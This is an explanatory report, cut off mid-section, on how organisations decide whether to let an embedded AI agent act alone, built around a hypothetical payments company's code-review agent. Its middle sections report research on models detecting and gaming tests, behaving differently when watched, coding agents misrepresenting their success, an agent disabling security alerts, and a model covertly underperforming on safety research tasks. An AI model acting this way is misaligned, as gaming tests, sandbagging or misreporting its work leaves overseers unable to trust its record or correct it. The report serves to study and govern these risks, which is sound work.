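# How organisations decide whether to trust an embedded AI system: internal disagreement and governance practices

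## What it means for an organisation to trust an embedded AI system

An embedded AI system is an AI system with a continuing role in an organisation's work and access to its data, tools or decisions. Examples include a system that sorts every incoming insurance claim and one that reads patients' records on a hospital ward and recommends treatment, but not a chatbot that an employee occasionally uses to reword an email. Many of the systems now taking on such roles are agents. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) defines agents as computer entities that perceive and act in an environment and largely or partly govern their own decisions. An organisation that adopts an embedded system has to decide how far to depend on it, and usually has to decide again when the supplier updates the model or staff start using it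 for work that nobody had in mind.

Engineers at a hypothetical payments company change its software many times a day. A second engineer reads and approves each change before it goes into production (the live system that handles real payments). The company has bought an AI agent that reviews each change by reading the code, running tests and leaving comments. After some months, the company must decide whether the agent may approve changes without a human.

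The engineers, security team, product managers and executives could agree on every fact in the agent's record and still want different decisions, because they stand to gain and lose different things. The engineers would no longer wait for a busy colleague to read their work, but they are also the people called at three in the morning when a bad change breaks the live system. The security team worries about rarer failures. One approved change that exposes card numbers could do more damage than a year of slow reviews, and an attacker who learned what the agent overlooks could write code that gets past it. Product managers have promised features by certain dates and mostly see review as a delay. The executives would welcome the savings, but they would have to explain a serious failure to the regulator.

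### Trust and reliance

In ordinary speech, trusting a system can mean thinking well of it or using it. Researchers distinguish between the two. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about trust between people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, but being willing to be vulnerable is not itself a risk. For example, a supervisor who would be happy to give a subordinate an important account runs no risk until she hands it over.

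Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, apply the distinction between trust and reliance to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do something. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but circumstances determine whether the person acts on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

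People can also rely on what they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. At the payments company, an engineer who doubts the agent may still approve whatever it has marked as clean because the release is due. She would count as a sceptic in a staff survey, but the approval records would show her relying on the agent completely. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, note that measures of trust and reliance have also diverged in experiments, so usage figures are a poor measure of what people believe.

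Trust also differs from predictability. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody tells him anything. An agent that never checks configuration files is equally predictable, but no sensible company would trust it with those files.

Applying any of this to a company is difficult because the 1995 model covers one particular person trusting another, and Mayer and colleagues excluded trust within a wider social system. People in a company also trust to different degrees. Saying that a company "trusts" its agent is shorthand for saying that those with the power to decide are willing to depend on the agent and have given it permissions to match. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), there has been little research on how the organisation around a system affects that willingness.

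### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with technical work but not with phoning an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The three qualities can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one may be enough to undermine trust. For example, a mentor who means well but does not know how the company works can damage a protégé's career.

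Benevolence is an awkward word for software, and the 1995 definition applies to a party that seems to act of its own volition. Lee and See therefore worked with terms that suit machines better, and matched them to the older ones:

| In people (Mayer and colleagues) | In automation (Lee and See) | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, now and in the past | How many faulty changes did the agent catch last quarter, and how many did it miss? |
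| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it trace what a change does to the rest of the software, or react to the look of the code? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether its present use falls within their intent | Did the vendor build it to approve changes, or only to comment on them? |

Lee and See argue from research on human relationships that trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. If a company trusts its agent only because of one quarter's good results, it may lose that trust entirely after a single night of poor performance.

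Benevolence and purpose match less closely than they did in 2004. Lee and See drew their examples from autopilots, ships' navigation and paper mills, where engineers had largely specified what the machine would do. Developers train current AI models rather than writing out their behaviour, and the result may not be quite what they intended. The designers' stated purpose therefore does not establish the system's intentions. "Intentions" here means the goals that the system's behaviour tends towards, including when nobody is checking, and implies nothing about consciousness. Evidence about a system's intentions is harder to get than a count of its errors.

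### Trusting too much and too little

A system's trustworthiness is distinct from the trust that the people around it place in it. Tielman and colleagues describe actual trustworthiness as how far a system meets the expectations and performance that its users require or its makers promise. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the task at hand.

Too much trust leads people to rely on automation where it cannot do the job, which Lee and See, following earlier work, call misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefit. Ulfert and colleagues point out that hospital nurses can compromise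 a patient's safety either by accepting a system's wrong suggestion about medication or by rejecting a correct one.

At the payments company, too much trust in the agent would let faulty code reach live payments. Too little would use up engineers' hours on harmless changes, and would let through some faults that a tired reviewer misses but the agent would have caught. Too much trust tends to produce a specific incident with a known financial loss, whereas the harm from too little is spread over the year and few companies add it up. An organisation that learns only from its incidents will probably become more cautious after each one, whether or not the agent has got worse.

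Even an accurate overall opinion of a system can mislead. Lee and See also consider the resolution of trust, meaning how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its specificity, meaning whether it attaches to particular functions and moments. Suppose the agent catches nearly every mistake in web page layout and about half the mistakes in currency conversion. A middling level of trust in the agent as a whole would be too low for layout and far too high for currency conversion.

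Calibration has limits as a goal. The National Academies committee cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust is enough to improve joint performance. Calibration does not help when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases, such as when an agent and its human reviewer miss the same faults. It can also be reasonable to rely on a system that performs worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. Finally, calibration requires a measure of trustworthiness to compare with trust, and Tielman and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a system's trustworthiness score can be compared with answers to a trust questionnaire.

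Distrusting a system is also different from not yet trusting it. In the account that Tielman and colleagues adopt, people distrust a system when they believe it may act against their interests. Someone without that belief may just be undecided. A new engineer at the payments company who has never worked with the agent needs experience with it. A security analyst who thinks an attacker could steer the agent's approvals needs that specific concern addressed, which another month of good average results would not do.

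### A series of permissions

Mayer and colleagues thought the question "Do you trust them?" incomplete until somebody adds "trust them to do what?" For an embedded AI system the addition is most of the decision. Lee and See discuss reliance as if a person switched automation on or off, but they say that they do so for simplicity and that reliance is often a matter of degree. What an organisation actually grants is a set of permissions: what the system may read, what it may do unasked, what needs a person's approval first, and who can withdraw its access. The payments company could set out its choice like this:

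| Permission | Today | One possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may read | Code, tests and past reviews; no customer data | No change |
| What it may do unasked | Run tests and leave comments | Also approve changes to help pages and internal tools |
| What needs a person's approval | Every change | Any change to code that moves money or handles card data |
| Who can withdraw its access | The head of engineering | The head of engineering or the security engineer on duty |

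With the proposal in this form, people no longer have to judge the agent as a whole. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people compare their trust in the other party with the risk they perceive in the situation, and act when the trust is greater. If that is right, a divided company can either gather evidence that raises trust or narrow the permission until the risk falls below the trust that people already have. A security team may let the agent approve a corrected spelling on a help page even if the team's opinion of it has not improved.

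An AI agent's permissions can be too general. In Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026), Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of Kovant, describes an agent that is allowed to query data on people's preferences. When booking one person's travel, it should see only that person's data. Otherwise, it can take an action that is valid in itself but wrong for the task, and checking a list of approved tools would not reveal the problem. Sarrafi also wants the controls that stop such actions to operate independently of the agent, so that the company does not rely on the agent to restrain itself.

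Mayer and colleagues observe that under a strong control system, people may attribute good conduct to the controls and learn little about the party being controlled. If a human reviewer has backed every comment an agent makes, the payments company learns less than it might suppose from six months of sound comments about how the agent would perform when approving changes alone. Permissions therefore have to change in steps as evidence comes in.

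### Developers and deployers

The payments company is a deployer, which means it uses an AI system that another organisation, the developer, has built. An AI laboratory that uses its own model to review its code is both developer and deployer. Its staff can examine the training data and the model's internal workings, compare the model with earlier versions, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The payments company can see only the agent's outputs, its own records of them and whatever documentation the vendor supplies. It may learn of an update only by noticing that the agent's comments have changed.

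The deployer, however, knows which parts of its software move money and what an hour of downtime costs. The vendor's test results come from other people's code, and ability in one domain does not reliably carry over to another. In Lee and See's terms, the laboratory knows more about the system's process and purpose, while the deployer knows more about its performance on the work the deployer cares about. The laboratory's better access also does not necessarily make it the better judge, since the people who examine the model may be the ones who built it or will profit from its release.

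A deployer cannot inspect a system's purpose for itself, so it has to rely on its opinion of the vendor. Tielman and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied how trust in a developer affects trust in its system, and they raise the same question about the manager who brings a system into a team. At the payments company, some apparent judgements of the agent could be judgements of the vendor's reputation or of the executive who signed the contract.

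### How common these roles are

Surveys from 2026 show that AI agents are spreading, but their estimates of how far differ. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Deloitte asked 501 senior leaders in the United States a more demanding question. Only 15% had reached large-scale deployment of several agents working together, and 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). Genpact, which sells AI services, found agents in production at 79% of respondents' organisations, but only 20% described their use as broad and consistent (EconoTimes,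 *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

VentureBeat has asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents almost exactly the payments company's question. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents in August said they already let certain changes go into production with automated checks and no human review, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer, and the percentage combines companies that already allow this with companies that only plan to.

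## What colleagues disagree about: reliability, intentions and acceptable risk

In six months at the payments company, the agent has reviewed 300 changes, and nobody knows of a faulty one it marked as clean. An engineer proposes letting it approve changes alone. A colleague replies that 300 reviews are too few. A security analyst considers the record good but thinks one leak of card data would cost more than the agent could save in years. A product manager has read that AI models can behave differently when they detect a test, and wonders whether a record built under constant human review shows how the agent would behave without it.

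All three objectors might say they do not trust the agent, but for different reasons. The colleague doubts its reliability, meaning how often it does the job correctly. The analyst is concerned about acceptable risk, meaning how often the agent could fail and still be worth using. The product manager is asking about the agent's intentions, particularly how it would behave if nobody were checking. In a meeting, people can easily confuse these objections and answer one with evidence about another. For example, another 300 clean reviews would partly reassure the colleague but would not address the product manager's concern.

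### Reliability

If the agent marks a faulty change as clean on a share p of all changes, and reviews are independent, the probability of completing n reviews without such a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, the probability of the company's record of 300 failure-free reviews is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that record even less likely, so the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

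The same calculation works for other numbers. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation is good once n is above 30 or so. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take 600 clean reviews, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. A single failure among the first 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

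The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. An agent that fails on one change in 200 would still get through 300 reviews without a failure 22% of the time, and one that fails on one change in 1,000 would do so 74% of the time. The engineer may believe the lower rate and her colleague the higher one, and the record so far is consistent with both views. But over the next 3,000 changes, the engineer expects about three failures and her colleague about fifteen. If the company keeps its human reviewers and continues to count failures, the results will probably show which of them was closer.

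This only works if somebody finds the failures. A fault can take months to surface, and a human reviewer who overlooks the same things as the agent will record faulty work as clean.

Most of the 300 changes also had nothing wrong with them. If one change in fifty is faulty, only about six of the 300 were. An agent that caught all six could still miss as many as 39% of faults (by the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so small a number). That does little harm while faults are rare. But if the company takes on a team of beginners and one change in ten is faulty, an agent that misses 39% of faults would wrongly mark almost 4% of all changes as clean. The engineers could get a better figure by planting 300 known faults and counting how many the agent catches, but that would be an artificial test, which matters for the product manager's objection.

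A record of 300 clean reviews helps predict the next one only if the next one is similar. A record on other kinds of change, or a vendor's test score, may not apply. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists several ways a score can mislead. A system may score well because the tasks or their answers were in its training data, or because it found a shortcut in the scoring. It may score badly because the tasks were impossible or because it refused to attempt them. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects both the mix and the length of tasks in real deployment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts drawn from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that the systems manage much shorter tasks on messy real work than the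 forecasts imply.

Updates to the model cause a similar problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after significant model updates, and when developers connect new tools such as web search, train the model further for a particular domain or let it take in longer inputs. At the payments company, each of these changes would at least partly restart the count. Clean reviews by the old version are still worth something if the vendor can show that little has changed, but the company then has to judge how much from the vendor's evidence.

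Failures may also depend on one another. If the 300 changes came in 30 batches of ten nearly identical edits, and the agent would get each batch either all right or all wrong, the company has in effect run only 30 trials. The ceiling on the failure rate is then about 10%. Dependence also makes failures more harmful. For example, an agent that cannot detect a certain kind of rounding error will miss it in every part of the software.

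### Acceptable risk

Colleagues who agree on the failure rate may still disagree about whether it is low enough. Let b be what the company gains when the agent correctly approves a change unaided, and L what it loses when the agent approves a bad one. If the agent fails with probability p, the expected value of letting it approve one change is

(1 − p) × b − p × L.

This is positive only when p is below b/(b + L), so that fraction is the highest failure probability worth accepting.

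Suppose a correct approval saves one hour of an engineer's time, so b = 1. The engineer counts a bad approval as about 50 hours of repair work, so her threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The security analyst also counts refunds, lost customers and dealings with the regulator, and puts the loss at the equivalent of 200 hours, which gives a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.5%. If both plan on the 1% ceiling from the 300 clean reviews, the engineer should say yes and the analyst should say no, even though they hold the same opinion of the agent.

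More evidence can sometimes end this kind of disagreement. About 600 clean reviews would bring the ceiling down to the analyst's threshold. But someone who estimates the loss at 10,000 hours would need about 30,000, and the company may not accumulate that many for years.

The analyst is also being cautious by using the ceiling. Strictly, the formula uses the probability that the next approval will be bad. Laplace's rule, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand, puts that probability at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. For 300 reviews this is about 0.33%, which is below the analyst's threshold. Two people who assume the same costs can therefore disagree because one plans for the worst failure rate the evidence allows and the other for the average.

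The calculation so far also holds only if human reviewers never let a bad change through. If they let one through with probability q, the threshold for the agent rises to (b + qL)/(b + L). With L = 200 and human reviewers who pass one bad change in every 200, the threshold doubles to about 1%. A company therefore needs to measure how often its human reviewers pass bad changes before it can calculate the threshold.

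The loss L is an average over accidents of very different sizes. The analyst may agree with the engineer that 99 bad approvals out of 100 would each lose 50 hours, but expect the remaining one to lose 15,000. That one accident raises her average to about 200 hours. Past incidents, insurers' figures and the experience of similar companies can help show how often such disasters happen, but the agent's clean record can't, because it contains no accidents. If one bad approval could put the company out of business, averaging is the wrong method, because the company would not survive to benefit from the other approvals.

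*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. In around 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. That 2% rate is at the engineer's threshold and four times the analyst's, though it may not apply to the payments company's agent, which reviews code rather than writing it.

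Part of a disagreement about risk remains after everyone has seen all the figures. The engineers get the hour saved, while customers bear much of the loss. How much weight to give that loss is a question of values, so someone with the authority to settle it has to decide.

### Intentions

Suppose the vendor's training happened to reward quick approvals, and the agent reviews carefully when a person will read its comments but passes almost anything when no one will. It would have produced the same 300 clean reviews as a sound agent, because a person at the payments company always read the comments. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the trial, so it does not address the product manager's worry about other conditions.

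Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives, makes the point exact. The odds that the agent has the hidden problem, after a clean test, equal the odds before the test multiplied by

P(clean test if the problem exists) / P(clean test if it does not).

If an agent would pass a test whether or not it is trustworthy, the probability of passing is 1 in both cases. Passing therefore does not change the odds that the agent is trustworthy, even after three hundred such tests.

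A somewhat better test helps only a little. Say that the product manager thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden problem, and that a test has a 30% chance of exposing it if it exists. A sound agent always passes. The probability of a problem after a clean result is then

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 3.6%.

A test with a 90% chance of exposing the problem would have lowered the probability to about 0.5%. Repetition can make up for a weak test, since five clean results from independent tests, each with a 30% chance of exposing the problem, would lower the probability to about 0.9%. But if whatever hid the problem from the first test also hides it from the other four, they add nothing and the probability stays at 3.6%.

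People who start far apart can agree about a test's quality and result, and reason correctly, without coming much closer together. A colleague who began at 50% would be at 41% after the same clean test, still far from the product manager. They need a test with a better chance of exposing the problem, and that depends on whether the system can detect that it is being tested.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

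Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from evaluations and half from real use, and asked which were tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That model scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks with tools, where human readers scored 0.996. In plain chat the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans 0.81. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, so a model may mistake real work for an evaluation.

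Later models appear to be better at detecting when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among models whose parameters are public, detection improved steadily with size. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, writes that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

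Most of the recent figures come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which another model typically grades. The scale in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts even a hedged remark that something might be a test, and gives higher scores to more confident ones. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) used similar measures to follow one of OpenAI's models through a stage of training meant only to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included none. In real traffic, reviewers confirmed a broader category, which also covers reasoning about grading and oversight, in only about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool.

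Counting a model's remarks misses whatever it does not write down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens behavioural tests as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity instead. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, a simple classifier trained on this activity could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in each of six models, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may be picking up differences that do not affect what the model does, so the result shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

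For the 30% in the calculation, what matters is whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and the results on this are mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that a model misbehaved covertly more often when this awareness was reduced and less often when it was increased. This suggests that tests make models look better behaved than they are.

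OpenAI has since found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

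The explanation seems to be what the models inferred the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas naming the right or wrong aim shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the sample was only six models.

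In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding one line to the prompt cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. It barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result may fit what Hsu and Arnesen found, despite the apparent contradiction, because the line stated the test's aim as well as revealing that it was a test. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

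A system may therefore pass a test but behave worse in real use, or fail one because it misunderstood an artificial situation. Neither the product manager nor the engineer can rely on the vendor's score alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one of three approaches, alongside monitoring during training and deployment and a deliberate search for failures.

Changing what the system has reason to believe while keeping the task the same would give better evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to separate motives by giving a model different beliefs about how its grader works. They cite a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, and as long as the coin stayed there, nobody could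 have distinguished this from looking for coins. The payments company can run a cruder test, such as secretly checking a sample of reviews in which the agent has no sign that a person will look, and comparing them with the rest. Examining a model's internals requires auditors with the necessary access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need that access, because a system that can both deceive and detect tests could look harmless when tested.

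### Whether to speak of intentions at all

Some engineers would object that software has no intentions, and that talking as though it did leads people to the wrong conclusions. The word suggests a desire that persists from one situation to the next, and models are often less consistent than that. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues, who gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. They told the models in some cases that their answers might be monitored and in others that they would not be. Depending on the model, the rate of following the rule differed between the two conditions by 5.1 to 49.5 percentage points. The difference also varied with the value at stake, but the researchers could not fully separate the value's effect from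 that of the wording. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة* cautions that the results do not show independent intentions to conceal anything, since the experiment measured the effect of information put into the prompt.

Training experiments give a related reason for caution. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, from Astral Codex Ten, discusses a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on badly designed graded tasks. The model cheated on tasks that appeared to be graded, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to cheating or grading. Anyone who had concluded that it "wanted to misbehave" would have wrongly predicted trouble on those unrelated tasks.

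Misjudging why a system acted as it did can also lead to the wrong fix. OpenAI has described an agent that disabled security alerts, which sounds like sabotage. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by Infobae, a user had told the agent not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and the agent took this to include the monitoring notifications. If that account is right, the fix is a clearer instruction.

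The case for attributing intentions is that it predicts behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it is trying to win than by trying to follow its code, without having to believe that it cares about winning. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment supports this view. Anyone who assumed that the models were trying to pass would have expected them to do better when told the right aim and worse when told the wrong one, while someone who assumed a fixed error rate would have expected neither. A company that has no idea of an agent's goals tends to treat its failures as accidents spread evenly across its work, and would have no reason to look for them where checking is weakest.

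People who agree that an AI system has intentions can still disagree about what those intentions are. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks, usually without writing down any decision to do less. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects the reactions. Some critics were alarmed at what looked like selective sabotage. Marcus Williams of OpenAI replied that there was no evidence of strategy. He offered the simpler explanation that the model treats the safety tasks as suspicious but does not want to refuse them openly.

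Williams's simpler explanation and the alarming one both attribute thoughts and wants to the model, but they predict different things. If Williams is right, the gap should also appear on suspicious-looking work unrelated to safety, and it should shrink when the prompt explains why the task is legitimate. If the model specifically tends to hinder safety research, such a prompt should make little difference. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which seems to fit Williams's explanation better but does not rule out the other.

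A model's written reasoning may not settle such a question. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% in an intermediate version of the model to 0.7% in the released one, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They could not yet say whether the released model behaved well for the right reasons or had stopped stating the wrong ones. An engineer who dislikes the word "intentions" and a product manager who uses it freely can both accept that this is an open question about how the model will behave next.

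### Sorting a real dispute

A group can often find out what it is arguing about by asking each person what would change his or her mind. At the payments company, these questions would do most of the work:

| Question | What the answer indicates | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent got through 3,000 more reviews of the same kind without a failure, would you agree to let it approve changes alone? | A yes points to reliability. | More counted reviews, planted faults, separate figures for each kind of change |
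| If we all knew that the failure rate was exactly 0.7%, would we still disagree? | A yes points to acceptable risk. | Each person's figures for b and L, the human reviewers' own failure rate, the cost of past incidents |
| Would you expect a different record if the agent had had no sign that anyone was checking? | A yes points to intentions. | Secret checks on real work, experiments that change what the system has reason to believe, audits with access to its internals |

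The question about a known failure rate is worth asking early, because the answer determines how much evidence the group needs. If the analyst would refuse at any rate above 0.01%, the company would do better to discuss her estimate of the loss, or to keep the agent away from changes that could cause it, than to spend a year collecting reviews in the hope of persuading her.

One person may give several of these answers. The analyst might want a lower failure rate and also suspect that a rate measured under supervision understates how often the system fails without it. It helps to write down each objection separately and agree on a test for it before anyone runs the test.

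Some objections will not fit the table. An engineer might still say no after 3,000 clean reviews, even though she accepts the analyst's costs and expects the agent to behave the same when nobody is checking. She may be objecting to the vendor, to the executive who signed the contract or to losing part of her job. She may have a good case, but another trial of the agent will not address it.

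## How a team splits into camps

A camp is a group of colleagues who share a judgement of an AI system and discount evidence from those who disagree. Colleagues can disagree about a system for years without forming camps. A year after the payments company bought its agent, the product team and half the engineers might think it is ready to approve changes alone, while the security team and the other engineers think it is nowhere near ready. Each side might also have stopped reading the other's reports.

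A team can split into camps without anyone planning it. People draw different lessons from working with the agent, and they pass their opinions on to colleagues who trust them. If they also start to judge evidence by who collected it, the two sides can stop learning from each other. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in short laboratory tasks and computer models, so any account of how one leads to the next is partly inference.

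### Different lessons from the same record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that moves whenever the system succeeds or fails. They model it with a Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two running totals fix the curve's shape: a for good experience and b for bad. The person's expected trust is the curve's average:

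trust = a / (a + b).

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. For someone who begins with both totals at 1, and so with trust of 0.5,

a = 1 + (weight on successes × number of successes)

b = 1 + (weight on failures × number of failures).

Suppose two engineers have read the same 20 comments by the agent, of which 18 pointed out a real problem and two were false alarms. One engineer gives successes and failures a weight of 1 each. Her totals are 19 and 3, and her trust is 19/22, or about 0.86. The other gives a failure ten times the weight of a success. Her totals are 19 and 21, and her trust is 19/40, or about 0.48.

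More comments of the same quality will not bring them together. If the agent is right a share r of the time, trust in the model approaches

(r × weight on successes) / (r × weight on successes + (1 − r) × weight on failures).

When r is 0.9, this is 0.90 for the engineer with equal weights and 0.47 for her colleague. Both are already close to their final values.

But a difference in starting points fades. Someone who began with b at 10 instead of 1, but used equal weights, would be at 0.61 after the same 20 comments and at 0.86 after 200. People may well start out wary of an AI colleague. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, 127 people who responded to a written scenario trusted a new AI teammate less than a new human one. If the Beta model is roughly right, these first reactions matter less in the long run than how people weigh what happens afterwards.

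Giving failures more weight can be reasonable. If a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time and a good comment saves her six minutes, weighting failures ten to one is sensible, for the same reason that colleagues can reasonably set different thresholds for risk. But her trust of 0.48 then does not mean that she expects the agent to be wrong half the time, and a colleague who reads it that way will think she has miscounted the agent's errors.

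Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each spent about an hour flying four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Failures generally changed trust more than successes did. The model's predictions of trust had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

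Not everyone behaved as the model predicts. Guo and Yang found "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down throughout, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost every time. The participants also had two advantages over the payments company, because they learned at once whether each detection was right and the drones' ability never changed.

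Even people who weigh successes and failures identically will disagree if they see different ones in their work. Suppose the agent has now left 200 comments, 180 of them correct. The engineer on release duty has to deal with all 20 false alarms, because they hold up releases, but she sees only 18 of the correct comments, because developers fix real problems before the work reaches her. With equal weights, her trust is 19/40, or 0.48. The security analyst reads a monthly list of the problems the agent caught. She sees all 180 correct comments and hears of two false alarms, so her trust is 181/184, or 0.98.

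The release engineer has arrived at the same number, 0.47, as the colleague who gave failures ten times the weight. A manager could tell them apart by showing both the full record, because the release engineer would rise to 0.90 and the colleague would stay at 0.47. A manager who assumes that all sceptics are badly informed will win over people like the release engineer but annoy people like the colleague.

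Companies with several AI systems have a further source of disagreement. *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams* (Chung and Yang, 2026) found that people differ in how their opinion of one agent affects their opinion of another. Assimilation, in which trust in one agent moves towards trust in the others, was more common than contrast, in which it moves away. After a bad month with the company's customer service bot, one engineer may therefore trust the review agent less, while another trusts it more.

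### What colleagues pass on

Most people at the payments company will hear much more about the agent than they see for themselves. According to the National Academies committee, research since 2004 has consistently found that a person's trust in automation influences other potential users and is influenced by them.

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to cover hearsay. When a colleague reports lower trust than one's own, the total for bad experience rises by

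hearsay weight × trust in the colleague × (own trust − colleague's trust).

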